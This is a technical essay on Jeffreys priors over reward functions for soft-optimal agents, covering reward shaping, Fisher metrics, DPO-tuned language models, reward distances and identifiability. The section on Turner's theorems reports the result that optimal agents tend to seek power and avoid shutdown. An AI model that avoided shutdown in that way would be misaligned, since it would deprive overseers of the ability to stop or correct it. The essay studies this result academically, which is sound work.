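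r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

This is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward. The policy fixes the first term, and the remaining terms are shaping, which is arbitrary because v can be chosen freely.

An agent with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 repeatedly faces the same two options and goes left 73% of the time. With v = 0, the formula gives rewards of −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right. With v = 3.13 it gives 0 and −1, and with v = 13.13 it gives 1 and 0. An observer can tell that the reward for left is higher by 1, but not whether left has a positive reward or right has a negative one.

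In a larger environment, the members of one class can look like quite different goals. For example, when the soft-optimal agent at the junction has α = 1 and every reward is zero, setting v = 0 in the formula gives equivalent rewards of −0.41 for going left, −1.10 for going right, −0.69 for each exit and 0 for the corridor. Every route totals −1.10, so the agent behaves as if it had no preferences, even though the individual rewards seem to describe a strong preference for left. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call rewards of the form α log π myopic, since their soft value is zero in every state and the agent gains nothing by looking ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that a common method of inferring rewards implicitly assumes an agent with such rewards.

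We can also use the formula to count dimensions. With S states and A actions in each, a reward function consists of SA numbers. Shaping accounts for S of these dimensions, one for each value v(s), which leaves S(A − 1). A policy has the same number of free parameters, because the A probabilities in each state must sum to one. A grid of 100 squares with four moves has 400 rewards, 100 shaping directions and 300 dimensions of behavior. If rewards may also depend on the next square, the reward function has 40,000 numbers, but behavior still has only 300 dimensions. The junction example has five rewards (two at the start, two at the junction and one in the corridor) and three states, which leaves two dimensions.

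For runs of fixed length, the reward function may also change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) writes the rewards that fit a given policy as the solutions of a system of linear equations. With T steps there are TSA rewards, and the solutions have TS free values, which leaves TS(A − 1) dimensions that affect the policy. The paper then adds assumptions to choose among the solutions, such as that rewards change as few times as possible.

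Restricting the reward function to a few features can remove null directions or leave some in place. If every run of the delivery robot lasts ten steps, the weight on time adds the same amount to every run, so it is a null direction. If the robot can finish early, the weight affects its behavior and is no longer a null direction.

All of this depends on exponential discounting. Some psychological research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, for example by giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t). Suppose we add 1/2 to such an agent's reward at one step and subtract 1 at the next. At the first of these steps, the two changes cancel, because the later loss has a weight of 1/2. But one step earlier they are worth 1/4 − 1/3 = −1/12, so the agent has a small reason to avoid that path. No fixed pair of nonzero changes cancels at both times. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse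 Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the behavior of such agents is generally not enough to identify even the correct optimal policy.

### A prior that is zero everywhere

When two separate rewards describe the agent with two options, the score after either choice has equal and opposite entries, and the Fisher matrix is

I = (p(1 − p)/α²) × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]],

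where each inner bracket is a row. Its determinant is 1 × 1 − (−1) × (−1) = 0, whatever the rewards are.

If ξ is a null direction, moving along ξ doesn't change the probability of any trajectory, so the score has no component along ξ and I(θ)ξ = 0. Since ξ is nonzero, the determinant of I(θ) is zero. This holds at every θ, so the Jeffreys density is zero everywhere and its total mass is zero. Normalizing the prior would mean dividing zero by zero. Observing more runs leaves the determinant at zero, because n independent runs only multiply the matrix by n.

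Damping, which adds a multiple λ of the identity matrix, makes the determinant positive, but it causes another problem besides its dependence on the parameterization. For the two rewards, the square root of the determinant becomes

√(λ(λ + 2p(1 − p)/α²)).

As the gap grows, this expression approaches λ instead of zero. The prior therefore has infinite mass even along the gap, where the correct prior is proper.

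### Volume on equivalence classes

A better fix is to use the quotient space, which has one point for each class of equivalent rewards. The Fisher metric has no null directions there. For soft-optimal agents with linear rewards, the quotient is especially simple to construct because the null directions are the same at every θ, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove.

Their result follows from the formula for the Fisher matrix. The squared length of a direction ξ is 1/α² times the sum, over the steps of a run, of the average squared advantage under the reward function with weights ξ. This sum is zero only if all actions in each reachable state have the same value under that reward function. The reward function then equals v(s) − γE[v(s′)] at every reachable state, where v is its value function, so it is a shaping term and has no effect on any policy. The set of reachable states is the same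 for every θ because a soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability.

Moving any distance in a direction that has zero length at one point therefore leaves behavior unchanged, and the equivalence classes are parallel lines, planes or higher-dimensional flat spaces. The same argument works for Boltzmann-rational agents wherever the derivatives exist. It can fail when rewards depend nonlinearly on their parameters, as in a neural network.

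Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention the quotient space as a way to extend their bounds on estimation error. They don't put a prior on it, but doing so takes only a few more steps. Let the columns of a matrix N span the null directions, and choose a matrix B whose columns complete them to a basis of the whole parameter space. Every parameter vector then has a unique form

θ = Bη + Nν.

Behavior depends on η but not on ν, so η identifies the equivalence class. The Fisher matrix for η is BᵀI(θ)B, which is invertible. The Jeffreys density on the quotient space is proportional to √det(BᵀI(θ)B).

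The choice of B is arbitrary, so we need to check that it makes no difference. Any other choice has the form B′ = BM + NC, with M an invertible matrix. Because I(θ)N = 0, the terms that contain N vanish, which leaves

B′ᵀI(θ)B′ = Mᵀ(BᵀI(θ)B)M.

The square root of the determinant changes by a factor of |det M|. This factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels when we normalize.

For the agent with two options, we could set the reward for going right to zero and use the reward for going left as the coordinate. The Fisher information is then p(1 − p)/α². We could instead require the two rewards to be equal and opposite, η and −η. The gap is then 2η and the information is 4p(1 − p)/α², so the density is twice as large at every point. Both choices give the same normalized prior on the gap.

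The junction has five rewards and two dimensions of behavior. One modeler might keep the rewards for going left and for taking the first exit, and set the other three to zero. When the two remaining rewards are also zero, α²I is the matrix calculated earlier, with diagonal entries of 2/9 and off-diagonal entries of 1/9. Another modeler might keep the rewards for the two exits, which gives the same diagonal entries but off-diagonal entries of −1/9. Both matrices have a determinant of 1/27.

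We can also multiply the nonzero eigenvalues of the full Fisher matrix. This is equivalent to choosing a B whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to the null directions. It works only if we know which eigenvalues are exactly zero. Estimates from sampled runs can turn a true zero into a small positive number, or make a direction that slightly affects behavior look like a null direction. Computing the shaping directions from the transition probabilities avoids having to guess which eigenvalues are zero.

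If the temperature α is unknown, we can treat it as a parameter alongside the gap Δ. The null direction at each point is then (Δ, α) itself, so it varies from point to point, and the equivalence classes are rays from the origin rather than parallel lines. Dividing all the rewards by α removes this variation, because behavior then depends only on the ratios θ/α. The Jeffreys prior on these ratios is the same as the Jeffreys prior on θ when α = 1.

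The result is a prior on equivalence classes. Each class contains infinitely many reward functions, and the Fisher metric doesn't determine how to divide the class's probability among them.

### Language models tuned with a KL penalty

Developers often tune a language model by rewarding good answers while penalizing it for moving too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. For a prompt x and an answer y, the aim is to maximize

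E[r(x, y)] − α KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, treats the prompt as the starting state and the whole answer as a single action, which makes this a one-step problem. The KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a known term, α log π_ref(y | x), added to the reward. The tuned model is therefore a soft-optimal agent with a shifted reward function.

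Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. (They write β for α.) They define two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and prove that equivalent rewards give the same policy. This is potential shaping in a problem with only one step. The run ends after the answer, so the only free values are those of the prompts.

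Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At α = 1, the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. Adding 5 to all three rewards doesn't change these probabilities. Subtracting α log Z(x) from the original rewards picks out one member of the class, with rewards of 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each is α times the log of the ratio between the tuned and reference probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues use this form to train a model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without training a separate reward model. Earlier methods often picked a different member of the same class by shifting the rewards to average zero.

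In the standard model of human comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. Adding a function of the prompt to the reward does not change this difference when both answers are to the same prompt, so these comparisons, like the policy, cannot show whether one prompt is better to receive than another.

For rewards that are linear in features φ(x, y), the Fisher matrix is

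I(θ) = (1/α²) E_x[Cov_y φ(x, y)].

The covariance is over the tuned model's answers to a single prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. A feature such as question difficulty is the same for every answer, so it has zero covariance and its weight is a null direction. Answer length varies, so its weight usually matters. If we treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, shaping can move reward between the tokens of an answer without changing the probabilities of whole answers or the Fisher matrix.

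The reference model also affects which rewards the prior favors, so a prior that treats two answers symmetrically as behavior can still favor rewards for one of them. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9. The Jeffreys prior on the tuned model's behavior is the coin's arcsine law, which puts half of its mass on models that prefer the second answer. For a model to prefer the second answer, that answer's reward must exceed the first's by more than 2.2α to overcome the reference model's preference. Including smaller gaps, about 80% of the prior's mass is on reward functions that favor the second answer.

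These formulas describe the exact optimum of the training objective. A real training run may stop short of that optimum, and then two equivalent reward functions could still lead to different models, for instance because one makes learning noisier.

### Distances that track regret

Researchers have also built distances between reward functions that ignore shaping, mainly to check whether a learned reward function is close to the intended one. These distances are pseudometrics, so they can be zero for two different reward functions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this makes them suitable for comparing rewards that differ numerically but lead to the same optimal policies. The Fisher distance is also a pseudometric on reward functions and becomes a true metric on the quotient space.

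*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the best-known example, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are drawn independently from fixed distributions over states and actions. The added terms cancel any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. This is 0 for rewards that agree up to shaping and positive scale and 1 for exact opposites.

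EPIC draws the next state independently of the current state and action, so it includes transitions that can't occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward function outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative that uses the environment's transition probabilities.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that remove both shaping and redistribution, then divide by a norm to remove positive scale. The result determines how a reward function ranks all policies by expected reward. The paper proves that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, the most that can be lost by optimizing one reward function when the other is the true one. EPIC gives neither bound under the paper's definition of regret, although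 it does bound the regret of optimal policies.

One of the standard forms that Skalse and colleagues use has a close connection to the Fisher metric. They pick any fixed policy and replace the reward function by

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the policy's value function. This is the policy's advantage function. The Fisher metric also measures a small change in the reward function by its advantages, but it uses the agent's own policy, which varies with θ, and it weights each state by how often the agent visits it. It also keeps the scale of the rewards.

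These differences can reverse which pairs of rewards count as close. Consider again the agent that repeatedly chooses between two options.

| Reward gaps compared | Probability of going left | EPIC distance | Fisher distance for one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and 10α | 73% and over 99.99% | 0 | 1.08 |
| 0.01α and −0.01α | 50.25% and 49.75% | 1 | 0.01 |

In the first row, both rewards rank the options the same way, so perfectly optimizing either would produce the same behavior. But at temperature α the two agents are easy to tell apart, because one often goes right. In the second row, the rewards are opposites, so optimizing the wrong one would always lead to the wrong choice. But at temperature α both agents choose each option about half the time, and an observer would need about 10,000 choices for the standard error to be as small as the difference between their choice probabilities.

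The Fisher metric describes agents at a particular temperature, including how consistently they pursue what they prefer. EPIC and STARC are therefore better suited to checking a reward function that someone plans to optimize much harder.

A STARC distance could also define a volume, and hence a prior, but the regret bounds wouldn't determine which distance to use. Skalse and colleagues show that the ratio of any two distances with both bounds always lies between two positive constants. That is enough for a regret guarantee, but differences between distances have a larger effect on volume in higher dimensions. If the ratio can vary by a factor of 2, the relative weights of small regions in a ten-dimensional space can vary by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

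## The prior when every reward function is allowed

If every state and action may have any reward, each class of equivalent reward functions corresponds to exactly one policy. A Jeffreys prior over these classes is then a Jeffreys prior over policies, and it does not depend on the policies having come from reward functions. When one branch of an environment offers more options than another, the prior still gives more weight to agents that take that branch.

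### One class for every policy

Cao and colleagues' formula showed that all rewards producing a given policy π with no zero probabilities form a single class, which includes the myopic reward α log π(a | s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this gives a one-to-one map between classes and policies for runs of fixed length. The map also covers infinite sets of states and actions if the log-probabilities are bounded. For runs of fixed length, "any reward" has to include rewards that change from step to step, since the policy can change too. We can handle this by treating each pair of state and step as a separate state.

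The same collapse happens in learning. Behavioral cloning fits a policy to recorded actions without using a reward function. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that one standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, when it searches over all rewards of the form α log π, solves the same problem as behavioral cloning on the same data, so inferring a reward adds nothing to copying the behavior unless the rewards are restricted in some way.

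### The density

The density of the prior takes only a few lines to calculate. Each state has its own action probabilities, so the Fisher matrix splits into one block per state. Every visit to a state shows the observer one throw of a die whose faces are the available actions. The block for state s is therefore the die's Fisher matrix multiplied by d(s), the expected number of visits. With A actions the block has A − 1 rows, so the visits multiply its determinant by d(s) to the power A − 1. Taking the square root and multiplying over states gives

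density(π) ∝ ∏_s [ d(s)^((A−1)/2) · ∏_a π(a | s)^(−1/2) ].

If the agent can visit each state at most once, d(s) is the probability of reaching state s. The second factor is the Dirichlet(1/2) density for a die. With that factor alone, the agent's choices in different states would be independent. The first factor links them, because the chance of reaching a state depends on what the agent does earlier. The temperature no longer appears in the formula.

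The total mass is finite whenever the expected number of visits to each state, d(s), has an upper limit, such as the length of the run or, with discounting, 1/(1 − γ). Replacing d(s) with that limit cannot decrease the density, and it leaves a product of Dirichlet densities, each with finite mass. For the junction with two exits and the corridor with one, this gives an upper bound of 9.87 on the total mass, which is actually 6.28.

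Without such a limit, the prior can be improper. Suppose an agent can stop or continue at every step, with no last step and no discounting. If it stops with probability p each time, it makes 1/p choices on average, and the prior density is 1/(p√(1 − p)), which has infinite mass near p = 0. A discount rate of 0.99 makes the mass finite, but about 76% of it lies on agents that are more likely to continue than to stop at each step.

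### Why open options get more weight

Consider an agent that first chooses between stopping and moving on to a state with k further options. The junction example is the case k = 2, with the corridor in the role of stopping. Let p now be the probability of moving on. The first choice contributes 1/√(p(1 − p)) to the density. The agent reaches the second state with probability p and has k actions there, which contributes p^((k−1)/2). Multiplying the two gives

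p^(k/2 − 1) · (1 − p)^(−1/2),

which is the Beta(k/2, 1/2) distribution, with mean k/(k + 1). For k = 2, the mean probability of moving on is 2/3, and 71% of the prior's mass is on agents that are more likely to move on than to stop. For k = 10, the mean is 10/11 and the share is 99%.

We can reach the same result without the formula. There are k + 1 possible runs, and a policy determines their probabilities and vice versa. Because Jeffreys' rule is invariant under reparameterization, the prior must be the one for a die with k + 1 faces, which is Dirichlet(1/2) over complete runs. Every run then has a mean probability of 1/(k + 1). The argument works for any branching tree in which actions have deterministic outcomes, and the number of runs grows quickly with depth. If moving on leads to ten yes-or-no choices in a row, there are 1,024 ways to move on and only one way to stop, so the mean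 probability of stopping is 1/1,025.

All of this holds before anyone has observed the agent. Agents that almost always stop look nearly alike, whatever they would do in the second state. Agents that usually move on can differ in k − 1 further ways that an observer would soon notice. The prior gives equal weight to equally distinguishable behavior, so it gives more weight to agents that usually move on.

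When k is large, observation corrects the tilt slowly. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, criticize the Jeffreys prior on these grounds. Their example has 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The prior acts like half an observation in every category, so the two categories that contain all the data end up with a combined probability of only 0.8%. By the same arithmetic, if an agent with 999 further options stopped in all three of its observed runs, we would still expect it to move on 99.3% of the time. Berger and colleagues recommend a Dirichlet prior with parameter of roughly 1/m for m categories. That would lower the figure to 25%, but the mean before any observation would remain 99.9%, since the new prior also treats all runs alike. (A reference prior for the probability of moving on would start from 1/2.)

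### Turner's theorems about optimal policies

Similarly, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The paper measures a state's power by how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

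Turner and colleagues define "most" without choosing a measure on the whole space of rewards. They take any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. A statement holds for most reward functions if, whatever the starting point, at least as many of these rearrangements support it as oppose it. One of their theorems applies when the possibilities after one action include a relabeled copy of the possibilities after another. Under some conditions on the environment, the first action is then at least as likely as the second to be optimal for most reward functions. A corollary is that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular terminal state. Because shutdown is often modeled as a terminal state, they conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

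Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, add a numerical bound and drop the assumption of optimality. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and death has the highest utility in only two of them. More generally, if each parameter setting that favors the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that favor the larger set, at least n times as many settings favor the larger set. The result covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes, including noisy rules.

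Pac-Man's choice has the same structure as the branching example with k = 2, and the Jeffreys prior gives the same ratio. The prior is symmetric across runs, so each is equally likely to have the highest total reward. A perfectly rational agent with a goal drawn from the prior would therefore stop with probability 1/(k + 1).

Turner and colleagues' theorem compares numbers of rearrangements and assigns no probability to any goal. They note that counting every rearrangement equally is a choice of measure, and that some may be more likely than others in practice, for instance because designers try to specify good rewards. The Jeffreys prior, by contrast, is a single probability distribution, so it is much more specific and needs more justification.

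The reasons for the tilt also differ. For an optimal agent, more options mean a better chance that the best outcome is among them. The Jeffreys prior instead depends on how many kinds of behavior an observer could tell apart. The difference matters if moving on is a gamble that leads to the ten options only 1% of the time and otherwise to a dead end. The probability of reaching the options is then 0.01p instead of p, but the 0.01 cancels when we normalize, so the mean probability of moving on is still 10/11. An optimal agent with independent, uniform rewards for the final outcomes would take the gamble only 50.4% of the time, since it would nearly always be comparing one dead end with another.

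The two results also differ in how they handle duplicate actions. Turner and colleagues' theorem compares the states an agent can visit, so two buttons that both stop the run count as one option. Under the Jeffreys prior on policies, they count as two actions, so adding a second stop button lowers the mean probability of moving on from 2/3 to 1/2 when k = 2.

### Whether to weight states by visits

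The tilt depends on measuring distances between whole trajectories. Researchers have considered other metrics on policies because the metric determines the direction in which the natural policy gradient, a learning algorithm, improves a policy. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, call the choice of metric "a non trivial problem". Sham Kakade's original proposal adds up the Fisher metrics of the separate states, weighted by how often the current policy visits them, which is the source of the factor d(s). Later work connected this metric to the Fisher information of trajectories. Another proposal uses the Fisher metric on the long-run frequencies of state–action pairs. For the junction, both metrics give the same normalized prior.

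Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014), in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, derive a metric on policies in three ways. Requiring invariance under certain natural maps between sets of policies, much as in Chentsov's theorem, gives a constant multiple of the sum of the states' Fisher metrics. Treating the set of policies as a geometric shape and embedding it in a larger space of probabilities gives the plain sum. Combining the policy with a fixed distribution over states gives a sum weighted by that distribution. They conclude that the right choice depends on the problem and on whether there is a natural distribution over states.

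Their three metrics all give the same prior. The weights are constants, so they cancel when the prior is normalized, which leaves an independent Dirichlet(1/2) distribution in every state. In the branching example, p then follows the coin's arcsine law, with a mean of 1/2 for every k. The tilt appears only when the weights depend on the agent's own policy.

The appropriate prior depends on how we would observe the agent. If we can only watch it act from the start, our data are trajectories, and the formula should weight states by visits. If we can place it in any state and record its choice, as in a laboratory test with a fixed number of trials per state, the unweighted version is correct. Jeffreys' rule can't be used to decide which kind of observation to assume for a prior over goals.

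### Rewards built from a few features

Reward functions matter to the prior again when we restrict which ones are allowed. Suppose an agent walks through 100 rooms in a fixed order and picks a blue or a red object in each. If every reward function is allowed, its choices in different rooms are independent under the prior. After seeing it pick blue in the first 99 rooms, we would still predict blue in the last room with probability 50%. Now suppose that the only reward is a weight θ on blue objects, the same in every room. The probability of picking blue is then the same in every room, and it follows the arcsine law under the prior. After 99 blue choices, we would predict blue in the last room with probability 99.5%.

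The choice of features can also strengthen or weaken the tilt toward open options. In the junction example, suppose that each of the three routes has a fixed score of −1, 0 or 1, and that the reward is θ times the score, with θ positive or negative. If the corridor has the middle score, no value of θ makes it the favorite, and the mean probability of going to the junction is about 83%. If the corridor scores 1, the mean is about 59%. The unrestricted prior gives 67% in the same environment.

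Turner and Tadepalli's results weaken in a similar way when rewards depend on features. They study *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. If any reward can be assigned to the final screen, the tendency to leave the first room is very strong, because far more screens require leaving than staying. They also consider rewards that depend only on the items the player holds, with a separate positive weight for each of four kinds. An agent that can explore three more rooms can get a sword as well as a key, so swapping the weights of these two items turns an agent that stays into one that leaves. This swap shows only that at least as many arrangements of the weights favor leaving as staying.

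### Is the collapse a defect?

The collapse is correct if we care only about what the agent does in this environment. Two reward functions that produce the same policy lead to the same predictions about the agent's behavior here, so a prior that distinguished them would add nothing useful. Allowing any reward function also implies that every pattern of choices fits some goal, and the unrestricted prior reflects this.

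But people usually describe agents in terms of goals because they expect the goals to explain behavior in situations they haven't observed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give transfer to a new environment as one reason to recover a reward function, and rewards in the same class can produce different behavior when the environment changes. The example of the 100 rooms shows that the unrestricted prior can fail even within a single environment. Someone who interpreted 99 blue choices as a preference for blue would predict the last choice well, while the prior still gives blue a probability of one half.

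Restricting the rewards solves this problem only if the features are right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly conclude that inferring rewards has a statistical advantage over copying the policy when a few features can describe the goal but the policy is hard to describe directly, and that copying has the advantage in the opposite case. A learner with enough data can test which description fits, but a prior over goals has to be chosen before the data, and Jeffreys' rule provides no way to choose the features.

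## How the prior depends on the environment and the assumed rationality

The prior depends on more than the features chosen for the reward function. The Fisher matrix measures how well two goals can be distinguished using a particular kind of data, so we also have to specify where the agent acts, which of its choices we see, and how it turns rewards into choices. Different assumptions about these give different metrics on the same reward parameters.

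### Raising the stakes

Suppose a delivery robot with temperature α = 1 values each parcel it delivers at θ, which may be negative. If it chooses between delivering one parcel and none, the reward gap is θ, and the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of about 69% that |θ| exceeds 1. If it chooses between delivering ten parcels and none, the gap is 10θ, and that probability falls to about 0.9%.

Both priors describe the same distribution of behavior, with half the mass on robots that choose their favorite option more than 85% of the time. But a robot that wavers over ten parcels must care much less about each one than a robot that wavers over a single parcel. The invariance of Jeffreys' rule doesn't prevent this difference, because it guarantees the same prior when we reparameterize θ, and here we kept θ and changed the experiment.

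If the observer sees one choice of each kind, the Fisher information is the sum of the two separate amounts, and the prior density is proportional to

√(p₁(1 − p₁) + 100 p₁₀(1 − p₁₀)),

where p₁ and p₁₀ are the probabilities that the robot delivers in the small and the large choice. The probability that |θ| exceeds 1 is then about 39%. Other mixtures of small and large choices can produce any value between 0.9% and 69%.

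Repeating the whole experiment does not change the prior, because it only multiplies the Fisher information by a constant. Watching each run for longer can change it. For the agent that chooses between the junction and the corridor, the mean probability of going left under the prior is 2/3 if we allow every reward function and watch whole runs. If we see only the agent's first step, we observe a single binary outcome, and the mean drops to 1/2.

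### Several environments at once

Runs in separate environments are independent once θ is fixed, so their information adds up:

I(θ) = n₁I₁(θ) + n₂I₂(θ) + …,

where n₁ is the number of runs in the first environment, and so on. The squared length of any direction is then a weighted sum of its squared lengths in the separate environments. None of these can be negative, so the total is zero only if every one of them is zero. The null directions that remain are those that all the environments share. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the same rule appears for two experts with the same reward function: their behavior identifies it up to the intersection of the two sets of null directions.

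Determinants do not add in this way. Suppose a robot's choices in a warehouse depend only on how much it values time, and its choices on the road depend only on how much it values energy. If both weights are unknown, either environment alone gives a determinant of zero and no usable prior over the two weights. Together, the environments give a determinant equal to the product of the information about each weight, and the joint prior is the product of the separate priors for each weight.

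How far can extra environments narrow down an unrestricted reward function? Cao and colleagues answer this for two soft-optimal agents with the same rewards but different discount rates or transition probabilities. Each policy determines the reward up to shaping, so both of these equations must hold for every state and action:

r(s, a) = α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)]

r(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

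Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in each environment. The reward is identified up to an added constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", which means that whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

for all states and actions, at least one of them is constant. In other words, adding a constant is the only change of reward that counts as shaping in both environments.

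*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. With S states, the two value functions have 2S unknown values, and the coefficients of their equations form a matrix. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2S − 1. If only the discount rate differs, the condition is that only constant functions of the state have an expected next value that is the same for every action.

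A small example shows how a second discount rate helps. At each step, an agent either stays in its current room or switches between rooms X and Y. Its rewards are 0.1 for staying in X, 1 for leaving X, 0 for staying in Y and −0.9 for moving from Y to X. Choosing X rather than Y as the next room always lowers the current reward by 0.9 and raises the following one by 1. With γ = 0.9, the loss and the discounted gain cancel, so a soft-optimal agent picks each room half of the time, as it would if every reward were zero. With γ = 0.5, the discounted gain is only 0.5, which leaves a net loss of 0.4, and an agent with α = 1 picks X only 40% of the time.

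The two discount rates must differ enough for the data to be useful. Suppose we know these four rewards only up to a common factor v. Near v = 0, we need about 25 choices by an agent with γ = 0.5 to estimate v with a standard error of 1. With γ = 0.89 we need about 40,000, although the rank condition holds in both cases. The median of |v| under the Jeffreys prior also changes, from 4.4 with γ = 0.5 to 176 with γ = 0.89. The difference in discounting plays the same role here as the stakes did in the parcel example.

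Cao and colleagues note that the estimated rewards are stable only if the equations are well conditioned, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example showing that, even when the rank condition holds, a reward learned from approximately optimal experts can lead to very poor performance in a new environment.

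Some parts of a reward function cannot be recovered from behavior, however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. If a robot gets a bonus on sunny days whatever it does, the bonus does not affect its choices. Observing experts under a different climate or discount rate does not help, because the robot still cannot influence the weather.

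A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Suppose the agent in the two rooms has only two steps left and its rewards do not change over time. In each room, its last choice depends only on the immediate rewards for staying and switching. Its choice one step earlier also depends on which room is better to be in for the last step, so it lets us compare rewards between rooms. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents whose actions can take them to every state and divide their time among the states in enough different ways.

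All these results assume that r(s, a) is the same in every environment. If the reward depends on the next state, changing the transition probabilities changes the average reward for each state and action, so the equations above no longer describe one shared reward function.

### Which choices the observer sees

Constant weights on the states cancel out of the prior when every reward function is allowed, but not when the same parameter affects choices in several states. Suppose that 99 of every 100 choices on the robot's rounds involve one parcel and the remaining one involves ten. An observer who follows the robot weights the two kinds of choice by how often they occur, and gets a prior probability of about 68% that |θ| exceeds 1. An observer who tests the robot equally often on both kinds gets 39%.

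Weighting by visits has a statistical advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can bound the error of a learned reward without assuming that the agent visits every state, because their measure of error gives little weight to choices the agent rarely faces. This low weight is a drawback for someone who worries mainly about rare situations.

In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) let the observer choose where each demonstration starts. One test environment is a grid of 36 squares with unknown rewards for water, mud and lava. It also has a "jail" square that the agent can never leave, where it acts at random whatever the rewards are. An earlier method, which chose starting points where the demonstrator's actions were hardest to predict, picked the jail every time and learned nothing. Choosing starting points by their expected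 information about the rewards worked better than choosing them at random. For the same total number of demonstrated actions, the observer learned at least as much from asking about individually selected states as from watching whole runs.

Calculating the expected information requires a prior over rewards, and Bajgar and colleagues use a uniform one between −100 and 0 for each type of terrain. Jeffreys' rule derives the prior from the experiment, so using this criterion to choose the experiment would be circular.

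Researchers also learn rewards from people's comparisons of two runs. In the standard model, a judge prefers the first run with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−D/α)), where D is the difference in total reward and α now describes the judge's noise. For rewards that are linear in features, the Fisher matrix is

I(θ) = (1/α²) E[q(1 − q) d dᵀ],

where d is the difference between the two runs' feature totals and the average is over the pairs that the researcher shows. With only two options, a comparison is the same experiment as a choice and gives the same prior. With three options they differ, even though both kinds of data determine exactly the same reward gaps. Take rewards of 8α, 4α and 0. When an agent picks one option out of three, the prior density at these rewards is 1.3% of the density at complete indifference. When a judge compares each pair once, it is 4.2%. The agent picks the best option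 98% of the time, so we rarely see which of the other two it prefers, while one of the judge's comparisons leaves the best option out.

Comparisons can also remove null directions. The shortcut gives a reward of 4 if it is open and −2 if it is closed. An agent deciding whether to take it responds only to the average reward, but a judge who compares a lucky run with an unlucky one responds to the difference of 6. Skalse and colleagues rank data sources by their ambiguity. In their ranking, one source is no more ambiguous than another if it can separate every pair of reward functions that the other can. The three options show that two sources can tie in this ranking and still lead to different priors.

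### Lowering the temperature

Temperature α affects the prior in the same way as the stakes, because behavior depends only on reward divided by α. For a single choice between two options, the prior probability that their rewards differ by more than 1 is (4/π) arctan(exp(−1/(2α))).

| Temperature α | Prior probability of a reward gap above 1 | Prior probability that the agent picks its favorite more than 90% of the time |
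|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 1 | 69% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 41% |

As the temperature α falls, the prior over policies stays fixed, but the prior over rewards concentrates around complete indifference, even though a lower temperature is supposed to describe a more rational agent. This happens because the prior always assigns the same share of its mass to agents that often pick their less favored option, and at a low temperature only an agent with a tiny reward gap does so.

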